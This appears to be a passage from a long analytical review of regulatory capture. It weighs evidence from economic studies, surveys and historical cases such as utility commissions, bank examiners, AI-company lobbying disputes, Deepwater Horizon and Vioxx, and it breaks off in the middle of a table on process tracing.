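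Evidence of the companies' intent is missing too. A bank may hire a former examiner as a reward for leniency, or because it needs someone who understands the rules. If it hires for competence, an examiner who hopes to work there has a reason to do the job well. Charles-Cadogan cites work by Kempf (2020) on credit ratings as a warning, since the hope of a better job can also motivate analysts to be accurate.

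In Charles-Cadogan's summary, Emery and Faccio (2025) found that firms became more likely to win government contracts after appointing recent former regulators, and that renegotiation later raised the price of some of those contracts. A former official's knowledge of the bidding process could explain the first result without any favouritism. The second is more worrying for taxpayers, though contract costs can rise for honest reasons, and government purchasing is a different activity from regulating.

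Charles-Cadogan's own contribution, dated October 2026, is a model of what an official might do with the prospect of a job. It treats the job as a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price that the holder can ignore if the price turns out to be too high. The official's gain from leaving is

max(α*V* − *K*, 0),

where *V* is the value of the firm, α (alpha) is the share of it that the official would receive as pay, and *K* is what the official gives up by leaving. Suppose α is 0.1%, *K* is $200,000 and the firm is worth $400 million. The official would receive $400,000 and gain $200,000. Now suppose the firm takes more risk and is equally likely to end up worth $100 million or $700 million. Its average value hasn't changed. But in the bad case the official stays put and loses nothing, and in the good case the official gains $500,000, so the average gain rises to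 $250,000.

An official in this position benefits from letting a bank borrow more and take bigger risks, even if that makes the bank more likely to collapse. Charles-Cadogan uses the model to interpret the failures of Lehman Brothers, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, but says the calibration does not estimate a causal effect. The paper therefore proposes a motive and a mechanism, but does not yet provide evidence that any official acted this way.

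The salary cluster, which Charles-Cadogan takes as support for the model's starting point, supports only part of it. The cluster shows that officials value the freedom to leave, but not that they expect to be paid in shares, and an official who leaves for a fixed salary gains nothing from a riskier bank. A researcher could test the model by checking whether officials are more lenient about risk, as it predicts, where the jobs they hope for pay in shares.

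### Shorter terms and fewer rate reviews

In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009), Leaver tested a specific prediction about capture against a rival. The study concerns the state commissions that decide how much electric utilities may charge. A commission lets a utility collect enough revenue to cover its operating expenses and earn a fair return on its assets. If expenses are $80 million and the utility may earn 10% on assets of $200 million, it can collect $100 million. If expenses then fall to $70 million, the utility keeps the extra $10 million until somebody starts a rate review, and it has no reason to start one itself.

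In Leaver's version of capture, commissioners with long terms are easier to buy off because they and the firm have time to build trust. Longer terms should therefore mean fewer reviews when costs are falling. In Leaver's alternative, the squawking model, regulators go easy on firms to avoid public complaints. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should worry more about their reputation and start fewer reviews. If a state shortens its commissioners' terms, the capture model therefore predicts more reviews and the squawking model predicts fewer.

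Five states in the sample changed the length of their terms between 1982 and 1990. Four ended up with shorter terms and none with longer ones. The biggest cut was in Pennsylvania, from ten years to five. Leaver compared utilities in these states with utilities in 24 states where terms stayed at six years or more. The table shows the share of utilities that faced a new review.

| | 1982 | 1990 | Change (percentage points) |
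|---|---|---|---|
| States that changed their terms | 63.6% | 4.6% | -59.0 |
| States where terms stayed long | 57.1% | 24.5% | -32.6 |
| Difference | 6.5 | -19.9 | -26.4 |

Reviews became much rarer everywhere, so the fall of 59 points can't all be due to shorter terms. A difference-in-differences study uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the change. If reviews in the five states had also fallen by 32.6 points, 31% of their utilities would have faced a review in 1990. The actual figure was 4.6%, so the estimated effect of shorter terms is a fall of 26.4 points.

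That estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if no state had changed its terms. They looked fairly similar in 1982, differing significantly on only 2 of the 14 characteristics Leaver compared. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 14.6 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall about 55 points larger than in the other states to one 2 points smaller.

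This alone would be a weak reason to reject anything, but Leaver also analysed 99 utilities in 39 states over the whole period, controlling for the firms, the commissions and state politics. Longer terms never made reviews less likely. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of a review. The rise was about 12 points for utilities whose expenses had fallen most, and there was none for those whose expenses had grown most. This fits Leaver's alternative well and is the opposite of what her version of capture predicts.

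Household electricity prices were also slightly lower where regulators' terms were a year longer. Leaver estimates the saving at about $20 a year for an average family, which looks too high. The estimate is based on a household using almost 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what an American home typically uses, so the saving was probably nearer $7.

Some rival explanations remain. The records don't consistently list who asked for each review, so some of the missing reviews may have been requests from utilities for higher prices. Leaver answers that if longer terms had brought more of these requests, prices should have been higher under longer terms, but they were lower. Commissioners on short terms may also start fewer reviews because they have less time to learn the job. Leaver replies that reviews dropped abruptly after terms were cut, whereas a loss of experience should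 have reduced them gradually. She still calls it a "thornier question" whether she has found evidence for her own theory than whether she can reject capture.

The rejection does not cover every theory of capture, because a familiar one makes the same prediction as Leaver's theory. In 1972 the economist George Hilton, who coined the phrase "minimal squawk", argued that commissioners who did not expect reappointment would go easy on firms in the hope of an industry job. Shorter terms would make finding that job more urgent. Leaver sets this explanation aside because laws had largely stopped commissioners from moving to jobs at the utilities, and looks instead at commissioners' reputations with other employers and their professional peers. But if some commissioners could still expect work from the industry, the fall in reviews might be evidence of capture.

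The Cicero Institute makes a related criticism. Leaver treats a captured regulator as someone who takes something like a bribe and doesn't care about reputation, but in practice a utility's opinion may be among those that matter most to a commissioner's career. The institute suggests checking whether shorter terms protected large utilities more than small ones, since large firms can both complain more loudly and offer more. It concedes that even this might not separate fear of criticism from capture. Leaver accepts that both motives could be present, and that firms could find it more effective to threaten complaints than to offer favours.

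### Two examiners for the same bank

When researchers compare states, the states may always differ in some way nobody measured. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, avoids much of this problem by comparing each bank with itself. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule fixed by law. A bank can't choose the easier examiner for a bad year, so if its rating regularly falls under one and recovers under the other, the examiners are the likely reason.

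Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both were applying the same rules. The gap alone does not establish that local banks had won over their local regulators. When the researchers tested the reasons for it, they found that state supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and that differences in resources explained some of the rest. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

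This is probably the cleanest comparison of regulators' decisions described here, and it counts against one form of capture. It doesn't show which supervisors were serving the public. State leniency was associated with more bank failures, but a state supervisor might reply that a lower rating in a recession makes a bank cut its lending, which hurts local shops and farms. To decide, one would have to compare the losses from the extra failures with the losses from the reduced lending.

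### Deciding how strict a regulator should be

Even with a good comparison, most of these studies don't establish what the regulator should have done. Researchers can use a legal threshold or a fixed rotation to isolate the effect of an incentive, but these methods don't show how many enforcement actions there should have been. Tai (2019) quotes Baxter's warning that a result isn't necessarily wrong just because a powerful group supports it.

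Leaver's theory comes closer than most to defining what the regulator should have done. In it, a review is worth holding when the gap between what a utility collects and what it should collect is larger than the cost of the review. If a review costs $2 million, the commission should hold one when a utility is collecting $10 million too much, but not when it is collecting $1 million too much, even though the utility would also prefer no review. This is a defeasible model of the public interest in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because a critic could argue that overcharging poor households matters more than the sum suggests, or that reviews also deter future overcharging.

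Applying it would require estimating the gap and the cost for each utility. Leaver had to rely on whether operating expenses had recently fallen. That is a reasonable sign that a review might be due, but it doesn't show that the review would have been worth the money. Without those figures, we can say that shorter terms probably made reviews rarer, but not how many of the missing reviews the public needed.

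## Surveys, interviews and press counts: who calls a regulator captured

Statistics rarely settle what a regulator should have done, so some researchers have asked people who took part in the rulemaking, or counted press reports. A lobbyist or campaigner who spent a year on a rule may know things that aren't in the public record, but also has a stake in how others judge the result.

### Winners and losers at the FDA

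Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, tested whether that stake affects the answer. She asked interest groups that had worked on 41 FDA regulations and guidance documents whether they would call the process captured. Haeder and Yackee, in *Policies that Bind?*, divide what is apparently the same set into 20 rules that went through public comment and 21 guidance documents. Guidance documents explain how an agency reads the law or plans to enforce it. They aren't legally binding as rules are, but Yackee (2021), in *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance*, notes that many scholars think their effect on policy is often just as important.

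Yackee gave the groups a common definition of capture, so they could not disagree merely because they used the word differently. Groups that had worked on the same policy still gave different answers. Those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured.

Yackee attributes this to self-serving bias, the tendency to blame an unfair process for one's own defeats. She also suggests that some groups may use the label deliberately to discredit a regulation they dislike. But honest answers could produce the same pattern. If drug companies really had captured some of these policies, the patient groups they defeated would have been right to complain.

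Companies that lost offer a better test. Yackee's article describes capture as a diversion of regulation toward the regulated industry, so a drug company that loses to a patient group has little reason to allege capture unless a rival company gained. If losing companies allege capture as readily as losing patient groups do, bias is the more likely explanation.

When two groups give opposite answers about the same rule, either one of them is wrong or they are using different standards for the public interest. One group's answer alone is therefore poor evidence about the agency.

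Adding up many answers does not solve the problem. Suppose nobody has captured an agency, but half of the groups that lose and a tenth of those that win say that somebody has. If 40 out of 100 groups lose, a survey of all 100 will find 26 accusations. If 80 lose the following year, the number will rise by more than half, to 42, solely because more groups lost.

Interviews with experts have a similar weakness, since people who know a policy well have usually wanted something from it. So do counts of accusations in the press, because reporters quote the participants. Politicians can also blame an agency to draw attention away from their own close relationships with companies, according to the political scientist Eva Heims in Futurum Careers' *Do industries influence government regulatory agencies?* An accusation can still be a good reason to investigate, because the losers may be the only people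 who want to report what happened.

### Opposite charges against AI companies

Many who accuse AI companies of capture are also fighting over how to regulate AI, and they disagree about what the companies are trying to do. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of seeking rules that are too strict. The charge, as Kahn (2026) summarises it in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain regulation that only it can easily comply with, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models. This would be entry-barrier capture.

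Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August 2026 that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributes this to the cost of computing.

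The exemptions, which anyone can check in the text of the bills, count against the simplest version of the charge, but a rule could still burden a rival just large enough to lose its exemption. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in annual revenue, but only about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year according to Kahn. Even a 1% cost, though, seems unlikely to stop a company that can afford to train a leading model.

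Delay could be a bigger barrier. Sacks predicts that an AI regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval. If Anthropic's models then moved through the queue faster than a newcomer's, many people would see capture, but the waiting times alone would not prove it. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, a neutral regulator may also approve familiar companies sooner.

The evidence of intent is hearsay. Gavin Baker, an investor, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. Even if the quotation is accurate, it shows only what Amodei expected, not that Anthropic sought regulation to bring it about.

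Others accuse the industry of corrosive capture, which weakens rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. Large parts of the technology industry opposed the bill "with all their might". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Anthropic's 2024 response to the bill, in which Amodei called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

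The two charges can both be true, since a company can support one rule and resist another. But a claim that "the AI industry" has captured its regulators is too vague to test unless it specifies the companies and the rule.

The industry's defenders reply that regulators need its help. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says governments often lack the expertise to know what to ask. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes industry influence, agrees that the government should collect as much information as it can from companies, but thinks they should be the subjects of regulation "rather than its author". All three accept that companies should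 supply information, but they disagree about who should decide what to do with it.

Groups outside the industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper that argues against a central AI regulator, lists some whose interests AI could threaten, including lawyers, media companies and the health-care industry. It treats such groups as a separate problem from capture by AI companies. But Carpenter and Moss's definition would probably cover a case in which lawyers persuaded a regulator to ban useful legal software to protect their fees.

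### What seventeen interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February of that year. Most of the experts worked at universities, research organisations and think tanks, and two were current or former congressional staff. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, which avoided one obvious conflict of interest but also excluded the people who would know best what the companies intended.

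The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. These counts show which kinds of influence worried the experts after a prompt, but they don't measure how much any of them changed policy.

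Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many were concerned about its influence. Their concern makes this answer stronger evidence than an accusation from the same people would have been, though the interviews are nearly three years old.

Most feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies had no reason to try this before they succeeded commercially. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Anthropic's revenue has since weakened the first reason but not the second.

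The experts also disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Some of the goals, such as innovation and protecting rights, can conflict, so two experts could disagree about whether the public lost anything when a bill failed.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence. Their definition does not require intent, and they do not claim to have found capture. They warn that accusations can be premature during an ongoing debate, and cite Yackee in questioning the sincerity of companies that accuse their rivals.

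### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) make the most sweeping case that the industry weakens regulation. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances.

Researchers had shared 25 of the 100 articles in a private forum because they concerned regulation and industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. To select these, Birhane and colleagues began with 24,629 search results, kept only those from Reuters, filtered the titles by keyword and by hand, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181. They found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75.

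The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters reports. The researchers had been sharing articles about industry influence, while Reuters was reporting the news, and most lobbying never makes the news.

Two members of the team labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and some of the same mechanisms for 44. Exact agreement is hard to reach with so many labels available, but for 35 articles, more than a third of them, the two had no mechanism in common. They settled their differences by discussion, so the total of 249 depends heavily on those discussions.

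Many of the mechanisms also fall short of capture. "Disregard existing laws" was one of the most common, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not changed the law or won over the regulator. The case for capture would be much stronger if the regulator repeatedly let the company off and the company had worked to bring that about.

Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms had. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency, and in their summary they write of "Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation". The counts can't support those claims. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what an investigator should look for.

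Their article does mention one promising case, a code of practice for general-purpose AI written with industry participation to accompany the AI Act. The code became weaker in each draft until its protections for human rights were optional. An investigator could use the drafts to see exactly what changed and when, and compare each change with what companies had asked for since the previous draft and with what governments and other groups had asked for. The investigator would still have to argue that making the protections optional served the public worse.

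### Requests that worked and requests that didn't

Yew and Judge look at technology that companies present as protective. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Encryption, for example, can protect people's privacy and also help a company argue that privacy law no longer covers its data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encrypted records to work out whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought the product in a shop.

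Yew and Judge argue that open-source releases and safety tests can help change the law by giving companies grounds to ask for exemptions or voluntary standards. They do not argue that the technologies fail to protect anyone, and a safety test can be good science while also being a convenient reason to postpone a law.

Their clearest example is Google's 2021 request that the European Union exclude open-source software from the AI Act. The final law exempts free and open-source systems, except for high-risk uses and a few other categories. Google asked for the change in writing and got much of it, which is better evidence than a count of meetings. But university researchers and small developers also had reason to want the exemption, and legislators might have granted it without Google.

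Google also argued that the law should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies over its dataset requirements, because companies using these technologies might be unable to give regulators access to the data. The final law contains no explicit exemption for them. An investigator who looked only at the open-source request would overestimate Google's influence. A fair study would list everything the company asked for before checking what it got.

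In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) come closer to a complete list, at least of public submissions. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. They wanted to know whether companies practised "information capture", which means gaining control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

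The comments gave little sign of it. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, and 38 organisations of several kinds made over half of all self-citations.

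This is good evidence against one worry, but citations are a rough measure of information. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and regulators may value that more than ten articles they could have found themselves. Tran and colleagues also left out supporting documents attached to comments. Businesses can leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

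Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules. They cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it.

### How the claims fare on the three-part test

None of these claims passes Carpenter and Moss's test, although some of the studies never set out to prove capture.

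| Claim or study | Model of the public interest | Shift in policy | Industry action and intent | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks on Anthropic | Partial: open competition and staying ahead of China | Missing: no rule shown to shut out rivals | Public support for rules; intent rests on inference and hearsay | Compliance costs by size of company; Anthropic's internal papers on regulation and rivals |
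| Wei and colleagues | 14 goals with no ranking | Missing: most interviewees saw no capture | Many second-hand accounts of action; little on intent | Officials' notes and diaries; testimony from company staff |
| Birhane and colleagues | Partial: polls that favour regulation | Examples, but no measurement | Press reports of action; intent mostly inferred | Successive drafts of rules, matched to each company's requests |
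| Yew and Judge | Not set out | One clear case, the open-source exemption | Google's request is on file; its effect is unproven | All submissions on the exemption; negotiators' papers |
| Tran and colleagues | Not set out | Not tested | Comments show what businesses submitted | Final rules, and logs of private meetings |

The most serious gap is in the evidence that policy shifted. The United States has few binding federal rules on AI, so there is little for anyone to have captured in the usual sense. Companies may have blocked new rules, but to prove it an investigator would have to show that the rules would otherwise have passed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make AI especially prone to capture. That risk is a good reason to keep records now, but the argument doesn't show that capture has happened.

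Industry action is the easiest part of a capture claim to document, and most of the research has focused on it. More interviews and press counts would mainly add evidence of the same kind. The European code and the open-source exemption are better places to look for evidence of the other parts, because the text of each changed on known dates.

### Who should make the diagnosis

If the participants are poor judges of capture, someone else has to decide. Carpenter considers several candidates in the ProMarket essay that proposed a capture index, and he has doubts about all of them. Courts regularly check whether an agency followed its statute, but they are poorly equipped to judge whether industry influence amounted to capture. Economists trained in cost-benefit analysis can show that a rule's costs exceed its benefits, but a rule can be inefficient for reasons other than capture. Senator Whitehouse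 suggested inspectors general, who investigate government agencies. Carpenter likes the idea because they have the tools to trace influence, but he fears they are too busy.

These objections are strongest if one institution has to apply the whole test. Its three parts require different skills, so dividing the work may be better. A court could say what the statute required, economists could estimate what the public lost, and an inspector general could find out what the companies did.

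Carpenter's index would need agreed criteria, which he suggests a president could set by executive order. He notes that officials tend to respond when others review their decisions against fixed criteria, such as costs and benefits. But the index should not include the number of accusations. If it did, an agency could improve its score by giving in to whoever complained most, and Yackee's results suggest those would often be the groups that had lost. A company could also threaten to complain, much as in Leaver's model, where regulators go easy on firms to avoid complaints.

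Academics have the time and training to apply such an index, but Carpenter points out that universities increasingly depend on money from governments and companies. He cites Zingales's evidence that business interests have had too much influence on economists. If Zingales is right, the people best qualified to estimate what a rule costs the public may favor the companies that want it changed.

Research on AI has the same problem. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". Each researcher may then be sincere while the field tilts toward the industry. Birhane and colleagues list the conferences on the harms of AI that large technology companies sponsor, and one of those conferences published their study. The sponsorship evidently didn't keep that criticism out, though nobody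 can count the studies that researchers decided not to attempt.

Even a study's research tools can come from an interested party. Tran and colleagues used AI models made by Google and Anthropic to extract and classify citations. They checked 623 of the Anthropic model's classifications by hand and found 620 correct. A check like this is more useful than an assurance of independence because someone who distrusts the researchers can repeat it.

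## Case studies that reopened famous claims of capture

Checking an accusation of capture usually requires reading what the agency and the industry wrote at the time. Researchers have done this for several famous cases, and their findings weakened most of the accusations. Four of the cases are American, with evidence ranging from a single letter to a bribery scandal. The most systematic study concerns the British drug regulator and the painkiller Vioxx.

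### A lawyer's advice to a railroad president

In December 1892, Richard Olney wrote to Charles E. Perkins, a railroad president, and made his famous prediction that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view. Olney also explained what the railroads could gain from keeping the commission. It would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people" and protect the companies from hasty laws, so Olney thought the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". According to Carpenter and Moss, the letter inspired both Bernstein and Huntington and was read out on the Senate floor.

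The letter may be slightly stronger evidence than Carpenter and Moss allow. An investigator looking for intent would hope to find a private recommendation that an industry make use of its regulator. But the investigator would also need Perkins's reply or a record of what the railroads did with the advice, and then evidence that the commission's decisions changed.

Olney gave another reason for the commission's weakness, which was that the courts had limited its functions. Its supervision could have been "almost entirely nominal" even if every commissioner had disliked the railroads. Huntington's documents are better evidence for the claim that the railroads captured the commission, though most date from decades after the letter.

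### The radio band

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which had just begun to regulate American broadcasting, decided not to make room for more stations by widening the band of frequencies they could use. The economist Thomas Hazlett treated this as a clear case of entry-barrier capture, in which existing broadcasters kept out competitors by keeping channels scarce. Carpenter and Moss think the economist Ronald Coase had prepared the ground for such claims in 1959. Coase had criticised the design of broadcast regulation without saying that anyone had captured it.

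David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record for the 2014 volume. According to Wallach's description of their chapter, Hazlett had relied heavily on one source, *Radio Broadcast*, and their wider search found many other opponents of expansion. Engineers worried that new channels would cause interference. Manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs didn't want commercial stations to take more of the usable frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

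This is a serious problem for the claim that broadcasters as a group wanted the band kept narrow. It doesn't prove that the broadcasters who opposed expansion had no effect, since the commission could have followed their wishes and cited the engineers as its reason. Ruling that out would require good evidence of the commissioners' own reasons. But the burden of proof is on whoever claims capture, and Hazlett's evidence fits a commission that followed technical advice at least as well as it fits a captured one.

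Hazlett continued to criticise the commission's origins in his later book *The Political Spectrum*. According to a review on Econlib, the book rejects the usual story that Congress had to act because stations were interfering with each other, and says the Commerce Department had already worked out how to recognise stations' rights to their frequencies. The Hoover Institution, drawing on the same book, says that Herbert Hoover wanted the government to decide who could use the airwaves, and that he gave up the department's power to enforce those rights, after which chaos followed. Hoover later wrote that one obstacle to legislation had been "the very success of the voluntary system we had created".

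If Hazlett is right, the public may not have needed the commission, which would help a claim of capture meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. It would help much less with the third part, because in his account a politician who wanted more control engineered the change, rather than a broadcaster trying to limit competition.

### The Minerals Management Service

In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) criticizes most observers of the Deepwater Horizon spill for going straight to why the industry had captured the offshore drilling regulator, with less attention to how far it had done so or whether capture helped cause the spill. The explosion killed eleven workers and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Carrigan grants that the agency was, at first glance, perhaps the clearest example of capture in recent history. Scandals there before the spill had involved bribery, lavish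 gifts, drug use and sexual misconduct with people from the industry.

Much of the worst behaviour took place in a part of the agency that did not regulate drilling. From the agency's creation in 1982, its royalty collectors worked in Colorado, while the staff who oversaw drilling worked mainly near the Gulf. A 2008 scandal concerned about 50 employees on the royalty side, who collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan suspects that, if anything, regulation interfered with revenue collection, because the offices had trouble sharing production data.

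The agency was also under political pressure to promote drilling. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which its staff testified. Regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. In 2006 Congress told the agency to try within a year to lease 8.3 million acres in the Gulf, nearly 70% of which had been off limits.

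Public opinion moved in the same direction. In April 1990, Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that they would put environmental protection ahead of economic growth. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills".

If elected politicians and most voters wanted more drilling, an agency that promoted it wasn't necessarily serving the industry at the public's expense. But this explains the agency's extensive leasing in the Gulf better than its loose supervision of drilling, because people can want more wells and still want an inspector to check the safety equipment on each one. The polls also don't show how people came to hold these views, and Carrigan acknowledges that the oil industry supported expansion too.

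Safety inspectors were also involved in the misconduct. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) found that accepting gifts had been common at the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Two inspectors flew to a college football game on a private plane with a manager from an offshore production company. One inspector told an oil company employee by email that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In June and July 2008, while negotiating a job with Island Operating Company, an inspector carried out four inspections of platforms where the company worked.

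Carrigan's point about the royalty office doesn't cover any of this. Still, the report documents conflicts of interest more than changes in enforcement. Gift-taking appears to have declined sharply after the agency dismissed a supervisor in January 2007, more than three years before the spill. Between 2004 and 2009, platform owners who used Island Operating Company had to pay $572,500 in fines. The next step would be to check whether inspectors who took gifts reported fewer violations than their colleagues did on the same platforms.

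*A Regulatory Wake-Up Call* (Bratspies, 2011) argues that adopting an industry's voluntary standards as official ones is an overlooked form of capture that in effect privatises regulation. This practice continued after the spill, when one of the main reforms made the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practices on safety management compulsory. Whether that is capture depends on how good the practices are, since an industry may know best how to run a rig but also have reasons to leave out expensive measures.

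The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) describes a rule on accident reporting that would make a good test for capture. In 2003 the drilling regulator indicated that it wanted companies to report the total hours their employees worked, which are needed to calculate injury rates. The final rule of 2006 left out this requirement. It did require companies to report any loss of control of a well, but that happened at most eight times a year in the Gulf, too seldom to reveal a trend. "Kicks", in which fluid unexpectedly enters a well, are much more common. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, recorded 7 in North America in 2006 and 19 in 2009. The comments on the draft rule might show whether the regulator dropped the hours because companies objected or because it had too few staff to use the figures.

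Many people still call the agency captured. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) blames the industry's long exploitation of a weak regulator, and The Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls the agency a textbook example. The national commission on the spill put more weight on the agency's design. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, and that it also lacked resources and technical expertise.

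These critics are probably right that the agency was too weak for its job, but under Carpenter and Moss's test, weakness counts as capture only if the industry worked to bring it about, for example by lobbying Congress to keep the budget small. Carrigan has made it hard to use the royalty scandal as proof of anything about safety, but nobody has settled why the agency required so little of companies drilling in deep water.

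### Mine safety after an accident

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners about two weeks before the rig exploded. An essay on Edge names capture as the underlying cause of both disasters. The mine regulator certainly had problems. *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014) argues that strictly following the safety measures in the mining law would have prevented all or nearly all such deaths. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the regulator's budget fell by 15% after inflation between 1979 and 2007, although American coal production had nearly doubled since 1973.

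Critics of the agency also point to a cycle in which an accident makes the news, Congress passes a tougher law, enforcement improves for a while, and then the industry regains its hold. Wallach summarises another explanation from Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who call it "conditional forbearance". In their account, the agency goes easier on mining companies when the political climate favours business, especially under Republican presidents, and gets tougher when a Democrat takes office or an accident shocks the public. The leniency would then be a result of elections, and appointing officials with purer motives would not remove it.

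If mining companies controlled the regulator, enforcement should stay lax whoever won the election, whereas under conditional forbearance it should change with the party in power. The effect of a disaster is less useful for telling the two explanations apart. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18–80% in the second year after a disaster. Either explanation can account for that, because even a powerful industry may lose influence for a while when the public is angry.

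The same study estimated that the productivity lost after a disaster cost 2.51 times as much as the extra safety was worth. The estimate depends on the dollar value assigned to a life, and many people will dislike the method. But anyone who says that ordinary enforcement falls short of the public interest should explain what is wrong with the estimate.

Wallach suspects that the distinction between capture and forbearance is too fine for many observers to care about. Those observers may be right, because companies can influence elections as well as regulators. Carpenter and Moss cite earlier work in which Gordon and Hafer themselves modelled how a company's political spending could deter a regulator. If mine owners' donations helped to elect a lenient government, voters would have approved the leniency, but the industry would still be partly responsible for it.

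### The charge over Vioxx

Vioxx was an arthritis drug that Merck promoted as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as ibuprofen. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks. By one estimate, it may have caused heart attacks in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans. About 400,000 people took it in Britain, where the authorities never published an estimate of the harm.

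Britain's Medicines Control Agency approved Vioxx in June 1999, before any other European regulator. Less than a year later, a Merck trial called VIGOR raised the first serious doubts about its effect on the heart. The agency and its expert committees discussed the drug repeatedly, and in December 2001 the main committee recommended a stronger warning on the label. The agency introduced the warning in autumn 2002. By 2004 it thought Vioxx probably increased heart attacks, but decided the existing warning was enough.

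Accusations of capture followed the withdrawal. Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, said that regulators had failed patients because of their "incestuous relationships" with drug companies. The *Sunday Times* investigated an adviser with close links to Merck.

Heims and Moxon tested the accusation by process tracing, a case-study method that breaks a proposed explanation into steps and checks each one against the documentary record. They chose three mechanisms that seemed likely in drug regulation, each of which leads to capture only if all its steps occur.

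| Mechanism | How it starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving door | Officials move between the regulator and the industry | An official stands to gain personally from helping the industry | The official takes part in the decision and argues for the industry's position | The official shifts the decision toward the company and away from the public interest |
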